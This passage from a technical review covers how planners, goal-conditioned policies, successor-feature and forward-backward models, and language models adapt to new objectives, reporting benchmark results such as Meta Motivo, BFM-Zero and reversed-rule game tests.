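$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. Perfect predictions give 0, and predictions with no relation to the truth give about 0.71.

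The team reports that error rose by an average of 138% when a model trained in one environment was used in another. A simple average of the published errors rises less, from 0.29 to 0.60, or 109%, so the figure seems to depend on how the errors are averaged. Either way, the models did worse outside their own environment than a baseline that assumes steady progress, which had an error of 0.54. A model trained on all five environments had an error of 0.28, so the problem was mainly a lack of varied training examples.

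Their alternative resembles the named properties of neurosymbolic models, but it needs no labels. A language model rewrites each observation as a list of objects and attributes, such as "mug, location: on the table", and does the same for the goal. The reward is the similarity between the two lists. This method scored 0.30 without training on the benchmark. When an agent used these rewards to rank its possible actions, its success rate rose from 34% to 56% on the household chores and from 23% to 35% on simulated science experiments. The method works when a goal can be described as a set of objects in certain states and a language model can read those states from text.

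### How planning exploits errors in the model

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value favours plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 256 plans are equally good, and the errors in the model's estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The highest estimate will then be about 2.8 standard deviations too high on average. Real errors are not independent, and some plans are better than others, but the bias remains. It gets worse if the planner searches among unusual actions, where learned models such as MuZero's predict less accurately.

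Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of model error by changing the dynamics while keeping the reward head and planner fixed. In one of their eight tests, for example, the agent's movement commands were turned by 90 degrees. This is the reverse of retargeting, but it separates errors in the model from errors in the objective. The average score fell from 0.68 in normal conditions to 0.27 after the changes. In examples from each task, the outdated model ranked a plan above an alternative that did better in reality.

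The model then continued learning from the results of its own actions, without rewards, for 500 episodes. Its prediction errors fell by 83% on average, and its best scores again averaged 0.68. The match with the original average is partly a coincidence, since scores ended up higher than before on some tasks and lower on others. A policy trained without a world model reached only 0.31 in the same number of episodes, even though it received rewards. Correcting the model was enough to recover much of the lost performance because the objective was stored separately and was still valid.

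Imagination training can exploit model errors too, since it also looks for behaviour that the model rates highly. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues trained actors for 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates inside a fixed model. Performance before any practice in the real game improved up to 50,000 updates but no further. Longer training also made the agents worse at learning from that practice later. The team's explanation is that the model predicts familiar situations well but represents the steps towards further progress poorly, so longer training commits the policy more firmly to what the model already covers. With the simulated walker, more imagination training helped throughout.

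*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measures how much new experience it takes to fill such gaps. It covers 69 game rules, such as a tile that rotates any piece placed on it. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules players must discover. Most of the screen stays the same from one move to the next, so a model that just copies the previous image gets 98.8% of the squares right. The researchers therefore scored only the squares that each rule changed.

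A small model trained on other games was tested on new ones. Without further learning, it came to predict only 10 of the 69 rules reliably, meaning with at least 80% accuracy that lasted to the end of the recording. When the model updated its weights after every move, it learned about four in five, and half of all the rules took no more than about 80 occurrences each. A version of Dreamer that also updated its weights learned only 9% of the rules.

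These were new games, so their dynamics were also new. But a new objective in a familiar environment can have a similar effect if it requires an interaction that never occurred during exploration. A planner can choose that interaction for the right reason only if its model predicts the result, and the new reward function does not supply that prediction.

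## Can a policy that never searches be trained to accept new goals?

A planner can switch to a new reward function between moves, but it may need thousands of predictions for each decision. An amortised policy avoids that computation, and it can handle more than one goal if the goal is part of its input.

### Goals as inputs

A *goal-conditioned policy* π(a | s, g) takes a situation s and a goal g and outputs an action a. The goal might be a location, a body pose or a written instruction. A *universal value function* V(s, g), introduced by Schaul and colleagues in 2015, estimates how much reward will follow from s if the goal is g. A network uses the same weights for all goals and can generalise to similar ones, whereas a table would need a separate column for each goal.

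Such policies are hard to train because most early attempts fail. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never push a block to the requested spot, so it receives no reward to learn from. *Hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns these failures into useful examples. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor is trying to reach cell 5 but moves from cell 3 to cell 2 and then to cell 1. The program stores this attempt with no reward, along with a copy in which the goal was cell 1 and the last move receives a reward of 1. From the copy, the agent can learn that when the goal is cell 1, moving left is worth 1 in cell 2 and 0.9 in cell 3.

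The copy is valid because the goal doesn't affect where each move leads. But the learning method must be able to learn from actions the agent chose for a different goal, as Q-learning can.

Relabelling can mislead the agent when outcomes involve luck. If a lever opens a door one time in ten, only the attempts in which the lever worked end on the far side. Relabelling those attempts with the goal "reach the far side" makes the lever look completely reliable. The agent also needs to see failed attempts at the same goal.

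### Storing where a policy leads

An agent that must weigh several rewards and penalties needs a more general kind of objective than reaching a given state. One option is to store predictions of which states it will visit instead of how much reward it will get. Peter Dayan proposed this in 1993 and called it the *successor representation*.

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let r be a list of the rewards in each state. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how brains might handle several kinds of reward, derives the values by adding up the rewards expected now, one step later, two steps later and so on:

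$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots)\,r = Mr$$

Multiplying the bracket by (I − γP) cancels every term except I, the identity matrix, so

$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s, with later visits discounted. The reward appears only in r. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that an agent can learn M from experience without building a model of individual steps.

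Suppose an agent has learned M while always moving right in the corridor. From cell 3 it visits cells 3, 4 and 5, so row 3 of M is (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81). The table shows the values Mr gives for different rewards, both for this policy and for one that moves left or right at random. Here the agent is rewarded for being in a cell rather than for entering it, so the values are 0.9 times those given earlier for the corridor.

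| Stored policy | Reward | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 in cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Always right | 1 in cell 5, −2 in cell 4 | −0.891 | −0.99 | −1.1 |
| Always right | 1 in cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1 in cell 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Best policy for this reward | 1 in cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

When a penalty appears in cell 4, the values change immediately, with no new experience. When the reward moves to cell 1, the new values are correct for an agent that always moves right, since it would never reach cell 1. But they don't help the agent choose where to move, because cells 2 and 4 both have a value of 0.

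The random policy's values are too low, but they rise towards cell 1, so an agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the higher value still heads for cell 1. The same rule can fail with other rewards. If cell 1 holds a reward of 0.6 and cell 5 a reward of 1, an agent in cell 2 should go right, but the random policy's values are 0.6 for cell 1 and 0.54 for cell 3, so the agent goes left.

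A change in dynamics causes a different failure. If a new wall separates cells 4 and 5, the agent that always moves right can no longer earn any reward, yet M still gives cell 3 a value of 0.81. Bumping into the wall corrects the row for cell 4, but the row for cell 3 stays wrong until the agent moves from cell 3 to cell 4 again and learns from the corrected row.

### Do people adapt this way?

Psychologists use this difference between changed rewards and changed transitions to test people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3, with the larger reward at the end of the A sequence. Participants then see only the later part of each sequence, starting from A2 or B2, with one change. In *reward revaluation*, the two rewards swap places. In *transition revaluation*, A2 now leads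 to B3 and B2 leads to A3, while A3 and B3 keep their rewards. Finally, participants choose between A1 and B1, and the right choice in both cases is B1.

A planner with an up-to-date model chooses correctly both when the reward at A3 falls and when A2 starts to lead elsewhere. Someone who stored only the value of A1 gets both cases wrong, because they never saw A1 again. A successor representation still links A1 to A3, so when the reward at A3 falls, the value of A1 falls too. But if A2 now leads elsewhere, that link is out of date, and the person still chooses A1.

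In two behavioural studies published in 2017, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. The result suggests that people store some predictions about where events lead, and Momennejad and colleagues described this as a subtler form of habit. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their work as evidence that people struggle when a change calls for a new policy, much like the agent that had only moved right.

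A planner that learned new transitions more slowly than new rewards could show a similar gap, so the gap isn't conclusive evidence of a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner as an alternative explanation, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

### Combining several stored policies

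A large environment has too many states for a full matrix M. *Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the list of states with a short list of features φ(s), such as speed or distance from a wall. The agent stores the discounted total of each feature it expects under a policy π:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ s,a,\pi\Big]$$

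If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w, then the value of an action is ψ(s, a)·w, and a new objective requires only new weights w. Other rewards can only be approximated, sometimes badly. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is the distance to the right of the middle, which runs from −2 to 2. The choice of w can reward moving right or moving left, but the best fit to a reward of 1 only in cell 3, the middle cell, is w = 0, which makes every action equally good.

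To avoid depending on one old policy, the agent can store successor features for several and apply *generalised policy improvement*. For each action, it works out the value of taking that action and then following each stored policy, and it picks the action with the highest value overall:

$$a = \arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

With exact features, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better. Suppose the agent has stored "always left" and "always right", with one feature per cell, and the new reward is 1 for each visit to cell 3. Either policy on its own leaves cell 3 and never comes back, so it collects a total of 1. But the agent can predict that moving left and then following "always right" would bring it back to cell 3. It makes the same choice every time it returns, so it shuttles between cells 2 and 3 without running a search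 and collects 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

### Preparing a policy for every reward

*Forward-backward representations* extend the idea from a few policies to a continuous range of them, and they learn the features too. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the method, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. A list of numbers z stands for both a task and the policy for it. Two networks, F and B, approximate the successor representation M of each policy π_z:

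$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. Multiplying by a reward r and adding up over all s′ gives the value of an action:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')$$

The sum no longer depends on the current state, the action or the policy, so the method uses it as the code z for the reward r. The value is then F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Training covers many values of z and makes each policy π_z choose the action with the highest value for that z. The method avoids the problem of the old policy because it trains a policy for the new reward before anyone specifies that reward.

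To give the agent a new reward, the developer scores a sample of n stored states and computes

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

For a goal state g, z is B(g). The weights stay fixed and the agent does no planning or training in imagination, whereas Keller and colleagues had to train a new actor in imagination for each task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to calling the fixed-weight approach "zero-shot", because the agent needs data labelled with the new reward before its first attempt.

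The methods differ in which objectives they can accept.

| Method | Objectives it can express | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy | goals of the type used in training | cannot weigh several rewards unless the goal format allows it |
| Successor representation | any reward that depends on the current state | gives values for one stored policy |
| Successor features with policy improvement | weighted sums of the chosen features | limited by the features and the stored policies |
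| Forward-backward representation | in theory, any reward that depends on the state | in practice, limited by the length of z and the training data |

The last three methods also assume that the reward depends only on the state. If the goal is to visit cell 2 and then cell 4, being in cell 4 earns the reward only if the agent has already visited cell 2, so the state would have to record that visit. A goal-conditioned policy can take the whole sequence as its goal.

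### Humanoids that accept new rewards

Researchers call large networks of this kind *behavioural foundation models*. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes them as agents that train without rewards and can then produce roughly optimal behaviour for broad classes of reward functions.

Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta built one, Meta Motivo, for a simulated human body with 69 control signals. Random exploration would mostly make such a body fall over, so training also rewarded the model for moving like the people in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. They tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and 990 new motions to copy. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each task, and also tested a planner that used the simulator itself as a perfect model and a goal-conditioned policy that accepted poses.

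| Agent | Rewards (average total) | Poses reached | New motions copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Planner with the true simulator | 178.5 | 73% | not tested |
| Goal-conditioned policy | cannot take rewards | 44% | 91% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million weights | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million weights | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the smaller model achieves 73.4% of the performance of agents trained for each task. That figure is the average of seven scores, four of which measure how well the model copies motions, the task closest to its training data. Giving equal weight to rewards, poses and copying lowers the figure to about 68%. On reward functions alone, the smaller model reaches 61% and the larger model 72%.

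The larger model compared better with the planner, earning about as much reward as the planner did with a perfect simulator. The planner still reached more poses. Planners that had to use a learned model did far worse than either. The planner with the simulator needed at least 30 minutes for a 300-step episode, while the smaller model took 12 seconds, including the time to label states with the new reward.

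A lower reward didn't always mean a worse result. Fifty people watched clips from the smaller Meta Motivo model and from the agents trained for each task. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful and found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases. The reward functions didn't specify much of how a body should move, and the motion-capture data filled in some of it. But the same bias toward familiar movement makes unusual goals harder, and the model struggles with movements on the ground. It also senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects.

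Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, brought the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controlled joints. The robot accepts rewards, poses and motions without retraining. The policy trains to maximise

$$F^{\top}z + \lambda_D Q_D + \lambda_R Q_R$$

where Q_D is a value function for human-like movement and Q_R is one for avoiding damage, such as pushing a joint to its limit. A new reward changes z and with it the first term, but nobody can remove the preference for human-like and safe movement by choosing a different z. Part of the objective is open to change and part is built into the weights.

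The policy scored lower under more realistic conditions. In simulation, a version that knew its exact physical state and faced the same physics in training and testing averaged 299 on the reward tasks. The version designed for the real robot, which senses less and trained with randomly varied physics, averaged 222, and 207 in a second simulator. In that second simulator, its average error in reaching poses was about a third higher on poses from a recording collection it had not trained on.

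When the robot performs a task badly, Li and colleagues can improve its performance by searching for a better z. They start from the calculated z and use the cross-entropy method, the sampling procedure that DINO-WM uses to plan, to find values that work better in a few simulated episodes. They are choosing only among policies the network already contains, so the weights don't change, but the agent needs new interaction with the simulator.

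Other humanoid controllers are closer to ordinary goal-conditioned policies. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses distillation and hides parts of the target movement during training, so a user can later specify only some of it. This makes goals easier to state, but the user still describes a movement rather than a reward.

All these models adapt to new goals in a familiar environment, but *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that behavioural foundation models fail when the environment changes. The corridor wall example suggests that they fail because F and B still store where actions led before the change.

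### What a general agent must know

A successor representation contains information about the environment. Rearranging its formula recovers the transitions under the stored policy, as P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, every agent that handles many goals must contain such information, however it was trained.

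The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed dynamics, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the *failure rate*.

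The proof works by asking the agent to bet. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability p. An observer gives the agent a goal with two options: press the button 20 times and see the door open at most k times, or press it 20 times and see it open more than k times. The agent must commit to one option with its first action. If p is 0.35, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The observer sees where it switches and concludes that p is about 6.5/20, or 0.33, without watching a single press. Similar questions about every state and action recover the full transition probabilities, with an error of at most

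$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.075. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this bound. But for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

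Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They then tested agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents broke the theorem's conditions by failing some goals completely, but the model recovered from their choices was still accurate on average, and it was more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

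Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a general agent while avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works. They note that their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent plans with it. For example, an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it, but an agent using the table would look up each action without searching.

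The bets require little planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that after the first choice the agent can move at random, since it has no deadline and will eventually reach the button often enough. Only the first choice shows what it knows. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that always chose between the two options by coin toss could have a failure rate of one half and would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds for agents that can't see the full state, but only if the goals refer to the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden dynamics.

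Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average one, which is more realistic. If δ̄ is the average failure rate on these bets, then for any number m between 0 and ½ the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2m}{1-2m}} + \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2m}{4m} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

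where n is now the number of attempts in each bet. The guarantee is weaker than the original in one respect. In the original bound, longer goals push the error towards zero whatever the failure rate, as long as it is below 1. Here the second term never falls below δ̄, so an agent with an average failure rate of 5% is guaranteed an error no lower than 0.05, however long its goals.

Nayebi proves that an agent that can't see the full state must remember any difference between past events that calls for a different confident prediction. Simple bets reveal only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. Recovering the probabilities requires repeated bets against lotteries with known odds. Even a perfectly recovered model isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

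*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) distinguishes these results about new goals from earlier ones about new environments. Adapting to a changed environment can require more knowledge than adapting to a new goal, because two environments with different causal structures may have the same transition probabilities. An agent that only receives new goals does not need to tell such environments apart.

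Nayebi stresses that how much of the environment an agent must model also depends on which goals it is tested on. For example, if none of a robot's goals involve the colour of the cups it handles, the theorem does not require it to know which ones are red.

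## How far can a language model be redirected by stating a new objective in words?

Users can give a language model any goal they can write down, whereas the humanoid controllers accept only the kinds of goal that their training covered, such as poses and rewards for movement. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a policy π(a | x) whose input x includes both the task and the situation. A user can therefore retarget the model by typing one sentence, without changing its weights, provided the model then does the task described.

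### How a sentence comes to work as an objective

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. People wrote that text for many purposes. An advertisement tries to sell something, a proof tries to convince, and a recipe tries to get dinner made. To predict how a document continues, the model has to pick up what its author was trying to do. In a simplified picture, its prediction averages over the possible aims g:

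$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_g p(g\mid x)\; p(y\mid x,g)$$

where x is the text so far and y is the continuation.

This training, called *pretraining*, doesn't teach a model to follow instructions, because on the web a question may be followed by more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore continue training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually also reward responses that people prefer. This *instruction tuning* teaches the model to take its goal mainly from the request. Each example pairs a goal with behaviour that achieves it, much as a relabelled attempt does in hindsight relabelling.

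The formula also suggests how an instruction can fail. Suppose a board position makes the usual aim of a game 99 times as probable as the reversed aim, and a sentence stating the reversed rule is 1,000 times as likely to occur in text with the reversed aim as in text with the usual one. The odds are then 1,000 to 99 in favor of the reversed aim, so the usual aim still accounts for about 9% of the answers. A real network may not calculate anything like this, but a strong enough habit could persist despite a perfectly clear instruction in the same way.

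### Three abilities that a new objective requires

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With six stones left, the right move is to take two, because a player who faces four stones loses. If the rule changes so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the right move is to take one, which leaves the opponent with five. Whatever the opponent then takes, the first player can leave them the last stone.

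To find the new move, a model must understand that taking the last stone now loses. It must also prefer moves that serve this new aim to moves that follow the familiar advice to leave a multiple of four, and it must be able to work out which move succeeds. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these abilities was missing.

Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model uses its competence for the goal it receives. Their score is

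$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of random choices, and R_capable is an estimate of what the model could achieve if it used its skills fully. They estimated the last number by testing the skills separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks whose heights it could measure only roughly. Two random blocks average 15 cm. If full use of its measuring skill would give a model 17 cm and it actually averages 16.4 cm, its score is 1.4/2, or 0.7.

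Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The scores are weak evidence about current systems because the team ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

### Who won, if the rule is reversed?

Asking who won a finished game tests understanding almost in isolation, because no moves are left to plan. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed finished boards from tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes to 14 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The prompt stated either the usual rule or its reverse, for example that the player with fewer pieces wins. Both conditions used the same boards, and guessing would be right half the time.

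| Words for the outcome | Direct answer, usual rule | Direct answer, reversed rule | Step-by-step answer, usual rule | Step-by-step answer, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Meaningless tags | 65.4% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| Tags defined as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2% | 53.5% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

Reversing the rule had little effect on some models' answers. When Molmo2-4B answered directly, it scored 63.3% under the usual rule and 34.1% under the reversed rule, close to the 36.7% it would have scored by giving the same answers both times. GPT-5.2, the most accurate model, fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the reversed rule.

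The averages allow a rough estimate of how often the old rule intruded. If a model reads boards with accuracy a and mistakenly applies the usual rule in a fraction f of the reversed cases, its accuracy in those cases is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

With the ordinary wording, this gives f ≈ 43% for direct answers and 16% for step-by-step answers, so writing out the reasoning removed much of the intrusion but not all.

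The gap nearly disappeared when the prompts used meaningless tags. For example, a prompt might say that the player with fewer pieces "is KAP" and ask who is KAP. The models could evidently work out which player met the condition but had trouble connecting that condition with winning. A user with an unusual objective may therefore get better results by describing the desired outcome directly than by redefining a familiar word.

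Alam also trained some of the models further. Training on one rule improved accuracy under that rule but lowered accuracy under the opposite rule below its starting level. Training on both rules in two of the games improved accuracy under both rules in the other two. Goal-conditioned policies likewise learn to use the goal only if it varies during training.

The effect is smaller for an easy game described in text. *Absurd World* (2026) asked language models to name the winner of a game about opening doors with goats behind them. They were right 98.9% of the time when the rule was that the first player to find a goat wins, and 93.3% of the time when the rule was that the last player to find one wins.

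### Planning without familiar names

Most planning tests change the names in a problem but not the goal. PlanBench, a common planning benchmark for language models, includes Blocksworld problems, which involve stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names in these problems with nonsense. According to the survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), this is meant to show whether the original problems were in the models' training data. The actions still have the same effects, but training text about stacking blocks no longer obviously applies.

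PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, so they are too easy for recent models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every action, property and object name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans.

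| System | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The drop has shrunk quickly as models have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the original domain behind the random names, but only in four of the eight domains. The random names reduced the number of problems it solved from 104 to 97 in those four and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

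Renaming the terms in a problem doesn't retarget the model, because the objective stays the same. But each problem has its own goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. To solve 231 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to follow the goal stated in each one, in a vocabulary it had never seen.

### Unfamiliar rules and disguised games

A model that plans for a new game must also predict the results of moves under that game's rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked them to work out the resulting positions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was exactly right 95.6% of the time after one move and 73.4% after five. When the names in the rules were replaced, its five-move score fell to 64.3% with random strings and 52.3% with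 ordinary words such as "chair". The researchers suggest that ordinary words did more harm because their meanings conflicted with the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans much better than 2.5 Pro in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, so it would presumably score higher here too.

One of the errors is especially relevant to retargeting. The written rules of a trading game called *farmers* leave out two rules that common sense would suggest, including that a player who buys one type of goods loses any other type they hold. When asked whether the rules contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omissions. But when it had to simulate the game as written, it still applied the missing rules.

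Other games keep the structure of a familiar one and describe it differently. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. When the numbers are arranged in a suitable grid, the winning triples are its rows, columns and diagonals. On average, six small and medium-sized models made optimal moves 93% of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 92% in the disguised version. Two models lost about ten percentage points, while the other four did at least as well in the disguised version. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries, yet 99% of its moves were optimal.

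Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the corridor one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They described grids with walls to the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they swapped the start and the goal. Unlike the stored table in the corridor, the language model receives the current goal as input before every move.

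The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but its moves towards the key suggest that objects can attract an agent because of what they are usually for, even when they don't help with the stated goal.

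### How written reasoning carries out a search

A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. In the reversed stone game, it might write that taking two stones leaves four, and that the opponent can then take three, leaving the model with the last stone. It can then reject that move and try taking one. Proposing a move, predicting the outcome, checking it against the aim and discarding failures amounts to a small search.

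Writing also lets a model do more computation than one pass through its layers allows. The fixed number of layers had made Millidge doubt that networks could search powerfully, but a longer text means more passes, and the text stores intermediate results between them. Schultz and colleagues' chess model learned to write out its search in a set format. General reasoning models use ordinary language and learn much of this behaviour from training that rewards correct answers.

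If z is the reasoning text, the probability of an answer is

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\; p(y\mid x,z)$$

and the same weights supply both factors. This is the main difference from the planners described earlier. In the planner built by Shen and colleagues, for example, a fixed procedure compares each predicted state with the goal. In written reasoning, learned habits determine which options the model lists, what it checks and when it stops. The stated objective is always in the input, but no program forces the model to score its options by it.

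Several results suggest that the reasoning models write before answering helps them. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, solved none of the planning problems with random names, while GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) had models estimate the expected result of a game. Direct answers were furthest from the rational value, step-by-step answers were closer, and reasoning models' answers were closest.

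It is harder to say how much of this is search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table first, which requires hardly any search. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read plans from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The classifiers could decode plans of several moves before the model had written any reasoning. After the reasoning, the activity carried more information about the next move and less about the wider layout. Some of the written reasoning may therefore elaborate a plan that the network had already partly formed.

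A model's written search can also be too weak for the task. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each play ten games of Connect Four against a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. None of them won a game, although all three beat a random player every time. The models had the game's ordinary goal and could clearly follow the rules, so they failed to win because they lacked skill.

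### When a familiar solution persists

Habit is easiest to see when a small change makes a well-known answer wrong. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the riddle makes sense with the ordinary meaning of the words. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

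The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

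All nine models ran without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so the test mostly measures what the policy produces without a written search. Gemini 3.1 Pro still dropped the riddle strategy in most of the altered cases.

Reasoning helps in some similar tests. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count the pieces on altered starting boards for chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). Three reasoning models scored above 26%, and two non-reasoning models scored below 10%. All five models are more than a year old, but the reasoning models' low scores show that habits can persist even when a model checks its answer in writing. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found that habits also persisted when models were given eight types of instruction that go against the conventions of their training.

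The habit can also affect the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes override unusual instructions that they are able to follow. In one example, a card-guessing puzzle had been simplified, but models reasoned as if it had a more complicated setup with two cards. More reasoning helps little in such a case, because the model is working on a different problem.

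## What changes when an external checker supplies the objective?

A reasoning model uses the same weights to propose options, check them and decide when to stop, so an old habit can affect every stage. Developers can instead leave the checking to a *verifier*, which is a separate program, proof checker or model. The *generator* proposes a candidate answer, the verifier scores it, and a search rule determines which candidates to keep and what feedback the generator gets before its next attempt. This *generate-and-test* loop runs until a candidate passes or the budget runs out.

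A search run outside the model can still depend on an objective stored in the model's weights. In the external planning that Schultz and colleagues tested, the language model supplied the values at the leaves of the search tree. In a generate-and-test system, the scores come from the verifier, which a developer can replace without changing the generator.

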